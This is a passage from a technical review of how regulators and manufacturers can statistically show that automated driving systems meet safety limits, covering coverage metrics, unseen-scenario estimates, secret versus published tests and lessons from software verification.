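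A regulator could also set limits by impact speed, without predicting injuries in every test run. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) sets a minimum average time between pedestrian collisions for each speed band. Dividing the average time between pedestrian encounters by that minimum gives the acceptable chance of a collision in that band per encounter. Setting limits by speed rewards a vehicle that slows down where a pedestrian might step out, because its remaining collisions happen at lower speeds.

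### Less serious events as a substitute

Deaths are so rare that most test programmes will never record one. Myers and Saigol support counting less serious events instead, citing a principle from workplace safety that the rate of minor accidents is correlated with the rate of major ones. If one collision in 1,000 is fatal, a limit of one death in 10 million runs becomes a limit of one collision in 10,000, and the number of failure-free tests needed falls from 30 million to 30,000.

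The conclusion then depends on the ratio being right. If one in 100 of this system's collisions is actually fatal, the system could meet the collision limit and still cause deaths at ten times the tolerable rate.

Ratios from human driving may be a poor guide for automated vehicles. A person who notices a pedestrian late often brakes a little before the impact, but a perception system can miss the pedestrian completely, so the car hits them at full speed. Werling and colleagues model such complete failures separately from ordinary measurement errors. A system with this fault might have very few near misses, because it stops comfortably for every pedestrian it detects. Conversely, a system that brakes hard for shadows would record many minor events, even if it rarely hurt anyone.

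Extreme value analysis avoids a fixed ratio. Analysts measure how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest ones and extend it to estimate how often collisions would happen. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues used this method to estimate collision rates from far less driving than the standard test requires, and that the estimates agreed with traffic statistics. But the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness, and the method could miss a fault that causes collisions without near misses.

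A regulator that accepts less serious events as evidence should ask for data from the same system on the ratio, starting with the impact speeds in its simulated collisions.

### Errors in exposure

An error in estimated exposure causes a proportional error in the expected number of deaths. If a scenario thought to occur every 1,000 hours actually occurs every 100, a system that exactly meets the limit per run will cause ten times the tolerable number of deaths.

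Estimates of how often rare scenarios occur often rely on very few sightings. Suppose a fleet records a scenario four times in 4,000 hours. The best estimate is once in 1,000 hours, but the 95% upper bound is once in about 440. The regulator is then uncertain about both the scenario's frequency and the vehicle's failure rate in it. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the error probabilities add up, so two 95% bounds are only sure to give at least 90% confidence in the combined result. To keep 95% overall, the regulator could require 97.5% for each, which would raise the number of clean tests needed from 30,000 to about 94,000.

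Exposure also depends on the system. Putze and colleagues object that the ISO 21448 example treats exposure as known from field data, although a system's choice of route affects which scenarios it encounters. A vehicle that prefers motorways will follow more lorries, and one that works only in traffic jams will nearly always have another vehicle ahead of it. A vehicle that leaves long gaps will probably experience more cut-ins than the human drivers in the field data. The manufacturer should therefore measure exposure again with its own system driving, at least for the scenarios that use most of the budget.

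### Which drivers to compare with

The tolerable rate also needs a justification. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Management Core*, note that manufacturers have to specify criteria for acceptable risk although nobody has yet concisely defined an "unreasonable" level of risk. The EU regulation's comparison with manually driven vehicles suggests an average driver as the benchmark, whereas the UN rules refer to a competent and careful driver.

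The average death rate is easier to measure, but it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or speeding. Suppose these drivers do 10% of the driving and cause half the deaths. The death rate for everyone else is then 0.5/0.9, or about 56% of the average, and a system needs 1.8 times as many clean tests to match it. These shares are invented, and real ones would be hard to establish because crash statistics do not cover how carefully people drive when they don't crash.

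A regulator could also ask for a system that is safer than both. Werling and colleagues require the system's injury rate, multiplied by a safety factor greater than 1, to be below the human rate. They apply this test separately to light or worse injuries, severe or worse injuries, and deaths. Another principle, GAMAB (a French abbreviation), compares a new system with existing ones. If those include automated vehicles, the standard will become stricter as they improve.

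The human accident rate has to come from driving similar to the system's. Myers and Saigol estimated 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour for the UK as a whole, but the rate for people driving in motorway traffic jams is probably far lower. Werling and colleagues warn that restricting where a system operates can therefore make its benchmark stricter. They also leave out collisions that other people cause and the system cannot prevent, so the comparison is fair only if the human rate excludes them too.

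The unit also affects how strict the limit is. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows about 0.8 deaths per billion kilometres for a vehicle averaging 120 km/h, but 3.3 for a shuttle averaging 30 km/h. A regulator concerned with the risk of a whole journey might prefer a limit per kilometre for slow vehicles.

Risk can also shift from one group to another without showing up in an average. A system might reduce total deaths by saving many car passengers, yet kill more cyclists. Putze and colleagues note that ISO 21448 also requires that no known scenario could lead to unreasonable risk for specific road users. Setting separate budgets for pedestrians and cyclists would be one way to apply this.

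The most workable benchmark is probably the average driver's accident rate on the same kinds of road, divided by a published safety factor. The regulator could then require better-than-average driving without identifying careful drivers in the statistics, and the public could see how much better the driving has to be.

### Cheaper ways to show that a system meets the limit

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 aim to reduce the number of tests needed. One is to test redundant parts of the system separately. Werling and colleagues consider a vehicle with a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The vehicle brakes if at least two of the sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.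 Reaching that estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data.

This would still be over 20 times the limit of one failure in two million in the blocked-lane example. Three equally good, independent sensors would meet that limit if each missed at most about one obstacle in 2,450. Showing this for one sensor at 95% confidence takes about 7,300 encounters without a miss, which is far more practical than six million.

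The saving disappears if the sensors fail together. If heavy spray blinded all three in one encounter in 10,000, the system would fail at least 200 times as often as the limit allows, and a test with 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal the problem.

Another approach, reviewed by Betschinske and colleagues, counts a more frequent event that comes before the failure. For example, an emergency braking system must wrongly predict a collision before it brakes for no reason. Suppose the limit is one false braking in 10,000 hours, and at most one false prediction in 100 leads to braking. The system then meets the limit if it makes no more than one false prediction in 100 hours. Showing this takes 300 hours without a false prediction, instead of 30,000 hours without a false braking.

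However, the manufacturer also has to show that no more than one false prediction in 100 leads to braking. That requires about 300 false predictions, none of which triggers the brakes. At one false prediction per 100 hours, collecting them would take 30,000 hours of driving. The method therefore reduces the driving needed only if the false predictions can come from other data, such as recordings made with earlier vehicles. The manufacturer would then have to show that the new system makes the same kinds of false prediction on that data as on newly collected data.

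*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a way to find the smallest set of tests that meets targets for coverage and precision. The method starts at the edges of each condition's range, where the required behaviour may change, and covers combinations of conditions. It then adds tests where the risk is high, to narrow the confidence intervals there. This avoids using most of the tests on easy cases, but a few hundred runs are still unlikely to be enough to show that a vehicle meets a limit of one failure in two million.

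*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) selects tests by risk in a pedestrian-detection experiment, favouring pedestrians who are small, partly hidden or in a crowd. This raised the discovery of critical failures from 34.0% to 98.5%. Engineers can use such a method to find faults to repair, but not to estimate the failure rate on the road.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing road testing, including redundancy, sequential tests, extreme value analysis and scenario-based testing. They found substantial shortcomings in each and concluded that none could fully replace road tests.

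## Covering situations and behaviours the tests might miss

A limit on failures in each scenario protects people only in the scenarios someone has listed. ISO 21448 therefore requires manufacturers to evaluate unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard recommends exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods for this purpose. A regulator who relies mainly on a set number of tests needs some other way to judge how much those tests leave out.

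### One test follows one path

Tests vary in the scene, what other road users do, and how the system responds. The scene includes the road layout, weather, light and starting positions. Once the test begins, the system and the other road users affect each other. Sifakis describes them as players in a game. The system controls its own speed and steering but not what anyone else does, and every action by either side changes the situation in which both act next.

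When another vehicle cuts in, for example, the system might brake, and the driver behind might then brake too or pull out to overtake. If the system changes lanes instead, it meets different vehicles. A test in which it brakes doesn't show how it would have dealt with the traffic in the next lane.

The number of possible drives grows very quickly with their length and the number of other cars. If a car cutting in can brake, hold its speed or accelerate each second for ten seconds, there are 59,049 possible sequences from a single starting position. Even if the system always responds to a given sequence in the same way, 1,000 tests cover at most 1.7% of them. With three such cars, there are about 206 trillion sequences. Many are nearly identical and others are things no driver would do, so nobody needs to test them all. But a tester can safely skip a near-duplicate only if the system treats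 the two alike, which is hard to know in advance for a learned driving system.

A vehicle's behaviour in a situation can also depend on how it got there. Li and colleagues found an example in the autopilot supplied with the CARLA simulator. At a junction with yield signs, the test vehicle started about 11 metres from where its path crossed that of an arriving car. It accelerated, crossed ahead of the car and stopped safely behind a stationary vehicle. After the first 2.7 metres of this run, it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second and the arriving car was 20.75 metres from the crossing point. When the researchers started a new test from exactly that state, the autopilot accelerated more slowly and collided with the arriving car.

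All eight autopilots in the study showed this inconsistency when accelerating, and seven showed it when braking. Apollo, for instance, needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when the test began at that speed than when the vehicle had already slowed to it from 30. A long successful drive therefore does not count as a pass in every situation along the way, and testers should vary what happens in the seconds before an event as well as the event itself.

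Another difficulty is that simulated road users can cause accidents themselves. Some follow a script regardless of what the tested vehicle does. Li and colleagues cite a method that placed scripted cars at random and ran them at constant speeds, and those cars were to blame for all 1,109 accidents it produced. Cars that react to the tested vehicle are not necessarily better. In one programme, they caused 151 of 192 accidents. Making other road users behave in more varied ways improves coverage only if a competent system could cope with what they do.

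### Behaviours that no test brought out

Two systems could each pass 1,000 cut-in tests by braking, with no car close behind in any of the tests. If there were one, the first system might brake a little more gently, while the second might steer into the next lane without checking that it is empty. Both would have a pass rate of 100%, and their test logs could be identical.

The statistics are still correct. If the tests were a random sample, 1,000 passes show with 95% confidence that the second system fails in fewer than 0.3% of cut-ins, counting failures from any cause. But the passes are almost no evidence of how it behaves when a car is close behind, and it might fail every time. If it does, its overall failure rate would be higher in places with more tailgating.

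A vehicle can also pass a test that required no response. Li and colleagues consider a merge in which both vehicles travel at the same speed and collide only if their distances from the merge point differ by 10 metres or less. If a tester picks both distances at random between 0 and 100 metres, a vehicle that ignores the other car will still avoid a collision 81% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest calculating beforehand which tests the vehicle would fail if it kept its speed, and using only those. This is sensible for testing whether the vehicle yields, but an estimate of the failure rate on the road has to include the easy merges too, because they occur in real traffic.

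A cautious system can avoid the behaviour a test is meant to examine. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of whether a vehicle keeps a safe distance when it changes lanes into a gap between two cars. One version of a system moves into the gap and comes too close. Another requires more space and stays in its lane, so the test provides no evidence about its lane changes. The same thing happened in the lane-change tests by Li and colleagues, where the autopilots Autoware, MILE and Transfuser did not change lanes. A criterion based only on collisions would have passed them.

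Testers should record whether each test produced the behaviour it was meant to test. If a system passes 1,000 lane-change tests but changes lanes in only 40 of them, the evidence about its lane changes comes from those 40. If it has no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 7.2% for 40 tests, compared with 0.3% for 1,000.

### Combinations on a grid

The most direct way to measure coverage is to divide each condition into steps and count the combinations tested. Suppose ten conditions describe a cut-in, including the gap, the closing speed, the rain and the height of the sun, and each is divided into ten steps. There are then 10¹⁰ combinations. Running them all at one simulated test per second would take 317 years, and 1,000 tests would cover one ten-millionth of them.

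Pairwise testing is far cheaper. It requires every value of each condition to appear at least once with every value of every other condition. Any two conditions have 100 combinations between them, so at least 100 tests are necessary. One standard design achieves this in 121, because each test covers 45 pairs at once. The same idea extends to larger groups of conditions:

| The tests include every combination of | Minimum number of tests | They can miss a fault that needs |
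|---|---|---|
| Any one condition | 10 | Two particular values together |
| Any two conditions | 100 | Three |
| Any three conditions | 1,000 | Four |
| Any six conditions | 1 million | Seven |
| All ten conditions | 10 billion | None on this grid |

Suppose a system fails only when a motorcycle cuts in on a wet road with the sun low ahead. The three conditions involved have 1,000 possible combinations, and a full pairwise set of 121 tests can include at most 121 of them. If each combination were equally likely to be the one that causes the failure, the set would miss it at least 87.9% of the time. Adding tests to cover every combination of three conditions would catch the fault, provided that the system failed in every situation matching that combination.

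That last condition is often doubtful, since dividing a continuous quantity into steps is partly arbitrary. In a simpler cut-in, for example, the gap might range from 0 to 90 metres and change at −20 to +10 metres per second. Steps of 10 metres and 5 metres per second give 54 cells, so 54 tests can achieve 100% coverage. Halving both steps gives 216 cells, and the same tests cover only 25% of them. Halving the steps for ten conditions would multiply the number of cells by 1,024.

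A cell can also contain situations of very different difficulty. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the EU's line is at a gap of 3.3 metres, so a cell for gaps from 0 to 10 metres would include both unavoidable collisions and easy stops. One pass at 9 metres would count as covering the whole cell.

Driving software can change its behaviour at a boundary that testers are unlikely to guess. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) found that Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, would not plan a lane change if the centres of the two lanes were more than 3.8 metres apart. On one simulated road they were 3.88 metres apart, so the vehicle could not reach its destination lane. A neural network may have similar boundaries, but an engineer could not find them in a line of code. In *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks*,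 Mori, Liang and colleagues (2022) formalised and evaluated the replacement of continuous conditions with discrete ones for driving functions that use neural networks.

Even with the steps settled, someone has to decide how much coverage is enough. Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, proposed starting from the distance a vehicle would have to drive in a conventional road test. They calculated how many scenarios corresponded to that distance and found that the number was around ten times what a developer could feasibly simulate. More computing power may have closed that gap since 2019, but it would not solve two other problems they listed, the lack of representative scenario catalogues and of good enough sensor simulations.

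### Conditions, databases and manoeuvres

A grid treats every cell alike, however often its conditions occur. A regulator can check whether the tests resemble the system's intended use by comparing them with its operational design domain. The simplest measure is the share of the domain's listed conditions that appear in at least one test. It can show that a system for city streets has never been tested on a roundabout, a gap that is easy to overlook in simulation. Li and colleagues note that CARLA's ten built-in maps have only two roundabouts in total, so randomly chosen routes rarely reach one.

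Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, also take account of how common each condition is. Their example has five factors (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed) with two levels each, which makes 32 categories that 32 tests could cover. The researchers compare each category's share of the tests with its share of real driving. They summarise the differences using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two shares for any group of categories. A value of 0 means the proportions match, and 1 means the tests and the driving have no category in common.

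A distance of 0.05 could mean that a group of categories makes up 5% of driving but none of the tests. A system that passes every test could then fail 5% of the time on the road, which is far too often if the regulator wants to confirm a limit of 1%. The assessor can weight the results to correct for categories that are tested too rarely, but not for categories that are never tested.

The true proportions on the road are uncertain, so the method gives a range for the distance. If the range is wide, the assessor needs more driving data. The method also depends on how people define the categories. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that safety guidelines require coverage of the operating conditions but leave the boundaries to other standards or expert judgement. In their simplified example, drizzle and a blizzard would both count as adverse weather.

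Their comparison also leaves out driving outside the operational design domain. Vehicles sometimes leave that domain, for example when a sudden shower wets the road and the system is designed for dry roads. A regulator needs separate tests of how the system recognises that it has left the domain and what it does next.

Many test programmes take their scenarios from a database of recorded driving. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, ask whether such a database covers all relevant aspects of the operational design domain. Even a large database can have gaps. A million recordings of motorway cut-ins include no roundabouts, and a fleet that records only in summer will record no driving in snow. An assessor should also check how much of the database the tests use. If the database includes 90% of the conditions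 in the domain and the tests use 80% of those, the tests cover 72% of the domain's conditions, although the manufacturer might report only the 80%.

Kim and colleagues counted what the driving system does, whereas all the measures above count what happens to the vehicle. Apollo's planning software sorts driving into 14 types of scene, such as following a lane, turning right at traffic lights or making an emergency stop. The researchers extracted 80 possible transitions between scenes from the code, counting staying in the same scene as a transition. They combined these with 32 things a nearby vehicle might do. They tested only 30 of the 80 transitions because the others needed map details that the simulator lacked or changes to Apollo's settings.

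The 520 hazardous behaviours recorded in 20,635 tests were traced to 15 underlying problems. One of these arose from an unusual order of events. The vehicle was supposed to change lanes and then turn right at a stop sign. The lane change failed, and the system planned a new route when the front of the vehicle was already past the stop line, so it classified the situation as ordinary lane following. But only the stop-sign part of the software could remove the virtual barrier that the system had placed at the sign, so the vehicle never moved again. Separate tests of the lane change and the right turn could have missed this problem.

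This kind of coverage comes closest to measuring alternative behaviours, but the tests included only one other vehicle, travelling in the same direction, and did not exercise 37% of the decision outcomes in the planning code. The method also depends on code with named scenes. A system in which one network performs the whole driving task has no named scenes, so testers would have to label its manoeuvres by observing them. For a stopped car ahead, the labels might be waiting, changing lanes, and pulling out briefly before returning. The system could still do something nobody had labelled, such as edging forward until it blocked both lanes.

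The number of failures found is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Li and colleagues report that the test generator DoppelTest produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with differences that should not have affected the vehicle's decisions.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

Coverage measures need a list of situations, and the list may be incomplete. Hauer and colleagues treat this like working out how many football stickers a collector must buy to complete a set. They start with the kinds of scenario found in driving data and how often each occurs. Then they add an imaginary missing kind with a chosen frequency and simulate how many encounters it takes to see every kind at least once.

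If the kind of situation or behaviour missing from the list occurs once in 1,000 encounters, about 3,000 encounters are needed for a 95% chance of seeing every kind, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. These numbers are nearly the same as for a test plan that allows no failures, because the rarest kind determines the result. They were almost the same whether the list already had 6, 15 or 45 kinds. One list that included known kinds as rare as one in 10,000 encounters needed about 46,000. Three of the four lists were invented, and the other was based on American driving data.

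Hauer and colleagues conclude that after 50,000 encounters one can be 99% sure that no unknown kind of encounter occurs as often as once in 10,000. More precisely, if such a kind existed, there is a 99% chance that the recordings would have revealed it. They add that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of mountains.

The method also gives little information about very rare kinds of scenario taken together. If 1,000 kinds each occur once in 100,000 encounters, together they make up 1% of encounters. After 50,000 encounters, about 600 of these kinds would be missing from the recordings. They would account for about 0.6% of future encounters, although each kind alone would be too rare to matter much.

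The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, addresses this total directly:

share of encounters of unseen kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once / encounters recorded

Suppose a fleet records 1,000 encounters, and eight kinds of situation appear only once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of an unrecorded kind is then 8/1,000, or 0.8%. This works because if we remove each encounter in turn and look for its kind among the other 999, we will fail to find it in exactly eight cases. The next new encounter is in much the same position as the one removed, so its kind should be missing from the record about as often.

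A regulator can combine this with the test results. Suppose that testers build their tests from the recorded kinds, in realistic proportions, and the results support a failure rate below 0.1%. In the worst case, the system fails every time it meets an unseen kind. The overall failure rate is then

0.992 × 0.1% + 0.008 × 100% ≈ 0.9%

Almost all of this comes from the gap in coverage. More tests of the recorded kinds would hardly change it, as the second row below shows:

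| Encounters of unseen kinds | Bound on failures in recorded kinds | Clean tests needed for that bound | Overall worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.90% |
| 0.8% | 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.81% |
| 0.4% | 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.50% |

The worst case is deliberately pessimistic, since a reasonable system will cope with many situations that are missing from the catalogue. If it failed in only one in ten of them, the overall failure rate would be about 0.18%. Testers can't tell which figure is closer to the truth from tests built from the catalogue, but they can from encounters sampled at random from real traffic, which include the missing situations in the right proportion. If the system handled 2,995 of those encounters without a failure, the 0.1% bound would apply to all its driving in that traffic.

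The 0.8% is an estimate, so the 0.9% is not a confidence bound. To get one, the regulator could freeze the list of kinds and record another 1,000 encounters. If eight of those were of kinds not on the list, the 95% upper bound on the unseen share would be about 1.4%. Adding the 0.1% for the recorded kinds gives a worst case of about 1.5%, with at least 90% confidence.

The estimate also depends on how finely encounters are divided into kinds. If all cut-ins count as one kind, few kinds will appear only once, and the estimated unseen share will be small. Distinguishing cut-ins by vehicle, weather, light and road surface creates many more kinds that appear only once, which raises the estimate. If every encounter counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100%. The regulator should therefore fix the definitions before looking at the data, then repeat the estimate with finer ones to see how much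 it changes.

In *SafePlanner*, each of the 15 underlying problems turned up at least twice, so the Good-Turing estimate for the share of hazardous behaviours with an undiscovered cause would be zero. The formula assumes independent observations, but these were not independent because the programme steered its search towards dangerous tests. Even if they had been, the estimate would apply only to further tests of the same sort, not to the 50 transitions that the researchers did not test.

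### When a hard test does not cover an easy one

Testers would need far fewer tests if each pass covered a range of milder cases. Li and colleagues show how this would work for a merge. They first calculate the hardest case the vehicle can manage. If the vehicle needs three seconds to reach the merge point, and cars on the main road travel at 50 km/h, an approaching car must be at least 42 metres from that point. A system that merges safely at 42 metres should also do so at 60 or 80, when it has more time. One pass at 42 metres could therefore cover every larger gap.

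The argument fails if the system does not always choose sensibly between going and waiting, as with the five autopilots that failed tests easier than ones they had passed. One of the five, Apollo, was also unnecessarily cautious in 12.7% of the merges with a yield sign, waiting when it could have gone safely. A search for collisions would not reveal this error.

Li and colleagues conclude that current test methods cannot provide strong enough guarantees, and they want developers to design systems that behave consistently. They find it hard to imagine how to ensure this in an end-to-end learned system. Their conclusion about test methods is strongest for those that test only the hardest cases and infer how the system performs in the rest. Random sampling does not rely on that inference, because it includes mild cases and counts any failures in them.

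A tester who concentrates on the boundary can use a modest number of extra tests to check whether passing there means the system also passes milder cases. If the system fails in 5% of the milder cases, testing 59 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The tester has to repeat this for each type of situation, since most of the autopilots with this fault showed it in only one of the four types. If a failure appears, the boundary tests no longer count as evidence for the milder cases.

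### How companies decide that they have tested enough

Manufacturers have to decide, every time they release software, whether they have tested it in enough situations. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies, mostly large vehicle manufacturers, in six countries. None reported an established method for telling when scenario coverage is sufficient, or when simulated scenarios are realistic enough.

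To improve coverage, one practitioner continually added scenarios from road data and sorted them by driving conditions. Another suggested using AI to generate new combinations, although a third warned that generated scenarios can become unrealistic. To decide when to stop testing, the companies used coverage figures, requirements set before the tests, and distance targets for each stage of release. Two practitioners said they relied partly on experience when the stopping point was unclear, and two said that time and resources affected how much they tested.

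One further criterion was whether the system's behaviour still matched expectations as the distance driven increased. This resembles the Good-Turing estimate, since both use how often something new appears to judge what is missing. Such an expectation is hard for a regulator to check, so a company could instead report how many new kinds of situation appeared in each successive 10,000 encounters, using fixed definitions. If the number fell from 40 to 12 to 3, the regulator could see that the catalogue was nearing completion for the roads where the fleet was driving.

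Nine interviews cannot establish what the whole industry does. The researchers found seven of the nine interviewees through existing contacts, and they relied on what people told them without inspecting the companies' tests. Someone they did not interview may have a better method. Still, a regulator should not accept a claim of "sufficient coverage" unless the manufacturer states what it counted, how it chose the categories and what it left out.

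### Published and secret tests

A regulator has to decide how much to reveal about whichever tests it chooses. One practitioner in *In the Driver's Seat* described predefined certification scenarios as a minimum standard, below a comparison with human drivers. Companies that fail a certification test may have to repeat it, so they want to find and fix the fault quickly. If the test stays the same, they can fix the system's behaviour in that test without fixing the wider problem.

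Suppose a learned driving system fails in 2% of cut-ins, and its developer trains it on 1,000 published tests until it passes them all. If the training improves nothing else, the system still fails in 2% of other cut-ins. A regulator who treated the published tests as a random sample would conclude that the failure rate was below 0.3%. In 1,000 new cut-ins from the same distribution, the system would fail about 20 times, with only about a 1% chance of failing ten times or fewer.

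Publishing the tests also has advantages, because other engineers can rerun them and point out any that no vehicle could pass, and the public can compare manufacturers. One practitioner complained that developers rarely share comparable results, and some practitioners suggested common benchmarks. If the tests are secret, a company that is refused approval may not be able to tell whether its system or the test was at fault.

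Most of these advantages remain if the regulator keeps only the exact values secret until the test. Afterwards it can release the tests it used, so that the company can appeal against a faulty one. It should then retire those tests, which would not stay secret even if it didn't release them, because the vehicle's sensors record every test. If the regulator instead reused tests, drawing 1,000 at random each time from a pool of 10,000, a company that took part seven times would have seen about 52% of the pool.

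Keeping the test values secret stops a developer from memorising particular tests, but the developer can still concentrate on the published kinds of scenario. If the list includes cars and lorries cutting in but no motorcycles, the developer has little reason to work on motorcycles. The regulator could therefore keep a few kinds of scenario secret too, as long as they are clearly within the operational design domain.

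Running equal numbers of published and new tests can show whether a developer has fitted the system to the published ones. Suppose the system fails five tests, all of them new. If both sets were equally hard for it, five failures would all fall in the new tests only about 3% of the time. The regulator would have good reason to run more new tests and base the pass rate on those alone.

A fixed list of tests, even a secret one, also suits some systems better than others. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt (2021) found that the same recorded drive may be a good test for one system and irrelevant to another, and concluded that each new system needs new tests. In the lane-change example, a tester would have to find the smallest gap that each system accepts and then try gaps close to it. Systems with different smallest gaps would face different tests, so their pass rates on these tests would not be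 comparable.

The regulator could calculate the pass rate from one set of tests alone and use a second set to look for faults. It would keep the first set secret and draw it at random, using the same procedure for every manufacturer. It would tailor the second set to each system. A failure in the second set would not count towards the ten allowed in the first, but the manufacturer would have to explain it before the regulator granted approval.

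## What carries over from software verification

Engineers have verified safety-critical software for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants for decades. Some of their methods require reading the program, which helps little when learned weights determine the behaviour. Others only compare inputs with outputs, so they also work for a learned driving system, with the same limits as for any other software.

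### Requirements, branches and conditions

In aviation, verification starts from written requirements. Engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They then measure structural coverage, the share of the program's structure that those tests exercise. If the tests never reach a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose.

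Suppose an engineer writes this rule: brake if there is an object in the lane and it is either less than two seconds away or a pedestrian. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line, so one test in which the vehicle brakes could be enough. Branch coverage requires every decision to go both ways, which adds a test in which the vehicle does not brake. For the most critical aircraft software, the industry standard DO-178C asks for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes four tests here:

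| Object in lane | Under two seconds away | Pedestrian | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
| No | Yes | No | Don't brake |
| Yes | No | No | Don't brake |
| Yes | No | Yes | Brake |

The first two rows differ only in whether the object is in the lane, the first and third differ only in its distance, and the last two differ only in whether it is a pedestrian. A rule with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations of true and false values, but 11 tests can be enough for MC/DC.

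These four tests would catch an "or" typed in place of "and". They could miss a wrong number. If the code used 1.5 seconds instead of two, tests at one and three seconds would still pass, with full coverage. They would also miss a forgotten requirement, because there would be no code for it. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) described the attempts to link structural coverage with software quality as preliminary at best.

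Engineers learn very little about a neural network from statement coverage or requirements tracing. The network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every camera image, so a single image can run nearly every line of its code. Statement coverage would be close to 100% after one test, even for an untrained network. An engineer can trace the requirement "stop for pedestrians" to training images and tests, but generally not to particular weights.

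Li and colleagues point out that software coverage also relies on reproducible results, because testers need to distinguish what they have explored from what remains. They can't do this reliably if an autopilot behaves differently when a test starts halfway through a manoeuvre.

### What a proof covers

A formal proof can cover every input that its assumptions allow, including those nobody has tested. For the braking rule, an engineer could prove that the program commands braking whenever an object in the lane is less than two seconds away. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes two uses of proof. Engineers can prove that a design has a certain property, for example that its parts can never block each other indefinitely. They can also prove that the finished program is consistent with its formal specification.

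Proofs can contain mistakes, and finding a mistake does not reveal how often the software fails. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce this problem, but saw a more fundamental problem in the fact that a proof applies to a mathematical description of the product and its surroundings. If the description assumes a dry road, a valid proof that the car will stop does not guarantee that it will stop on ice. A bridge designer can allow for differences between the model and reality by making the bridge stronger than the model requires, but software has no comparable measure of strength.

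In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no application simple enough for a proof of correctness to give practically complete assurance. Engineers have since proved some complete programs correct, such as the small operating-system kernel seL4, but those proofs still rest on assumptions about the hardware.

The main obstacle to verifying a learned driving system is writing the specification. Engineers can prove some properties of a network, for instance that slightly brightening a given image will not change how the network classifies it. But nobody has a mathematical definition of how a pedestrian looks to a camera in every posture, coat and light, so engineers cannot state "this network detects every pedestrian" in a form they could prove.

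### Coverage inside a neural network

Researchers have tried to replace code coverage with measures of activity inside the network. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. Later measures divide each neuron's output into ranges or, in imitation of MC/DC, check how neurons in one layer affect those in the next.

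Simple neuron coverage can be very easy to achieve. Suppose a network has a million neurons and each responds to a random 10% of images. After 100 images, only about 27 neurons would still be inactive, so coverage would exceed 99.99%. A regulator would learn almost nothing from that figure, since 100 images is about four seconds of video.

The evidence that higher coverage finds more faults is poor. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes earlier successes mainly to searching for images that fool the network, not to the coverage reached. When Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated tests to increase neuron coverage, the tests found fewer defects and looked less natural, and the networks' outputs were more biased towards certain categories.

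Like statement coverage, neuron coverage has a weakness as a condition for approval, because it does not estimate how often the vehicle will fail. There is also less reason to think that raising it exposes faults than there is for statement coverage. A developer might still use unusual activity in a network to choose images for closer inspection.

### Scenario tests and road miles

Testers who only compare inputs with outputs don't need to understand the weights. They still have to choose the inputs, and software researchers have studied that choice since long before automated driving. Zhao and colleagues match the two main kinds of driving test with two ways of testing ordinary software:

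| Software testing | Driving tests | How testers choose the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Partition testing | Scenario-based tests | Divide the possible inputs into classes, then try some from each |
| Random testing | Road miles | Draw inputs at random, in proportion to how often they occur in use |

In scenario-based testing, logical scenarios such as cut-ins and merges are the classes, and each concrete scenario is one input. Zhao and colleagues conclude that scenario-based tests are better for finding faults, and that road miles are better for deciding whether to accept a system. But weighted scenario results can also give a failure rate, and road miles also reveal faults.

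Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found that partition testing, which divides a program's inputs into classes and tests each class, was usually only slightly better at finding faults than random testing. In one case from earlier research, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 tests chosen from 25 classes. Partition testing did much better only when some small classes had high failure rates, so it helped testers who already suspected where the failures were. Making the classes more uniform, so that their members tended to pass or fail together, had little effect.

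Partition tests are particularly weak grounds for approval. Hamlet and Taylor estimate that passing one test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that a program fails less than about once in 25 uses. Showing with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses takes about 4.6 million random tests without a failure. A regulator should therefore not treat one clean run in each of 100 functional scenarios as proof of a very low failure rate, however carefully an engineer chose the scenarios. Tests that developers have already used to guide repairs are even weaker evidence, as are published tests that a developer has trained on.

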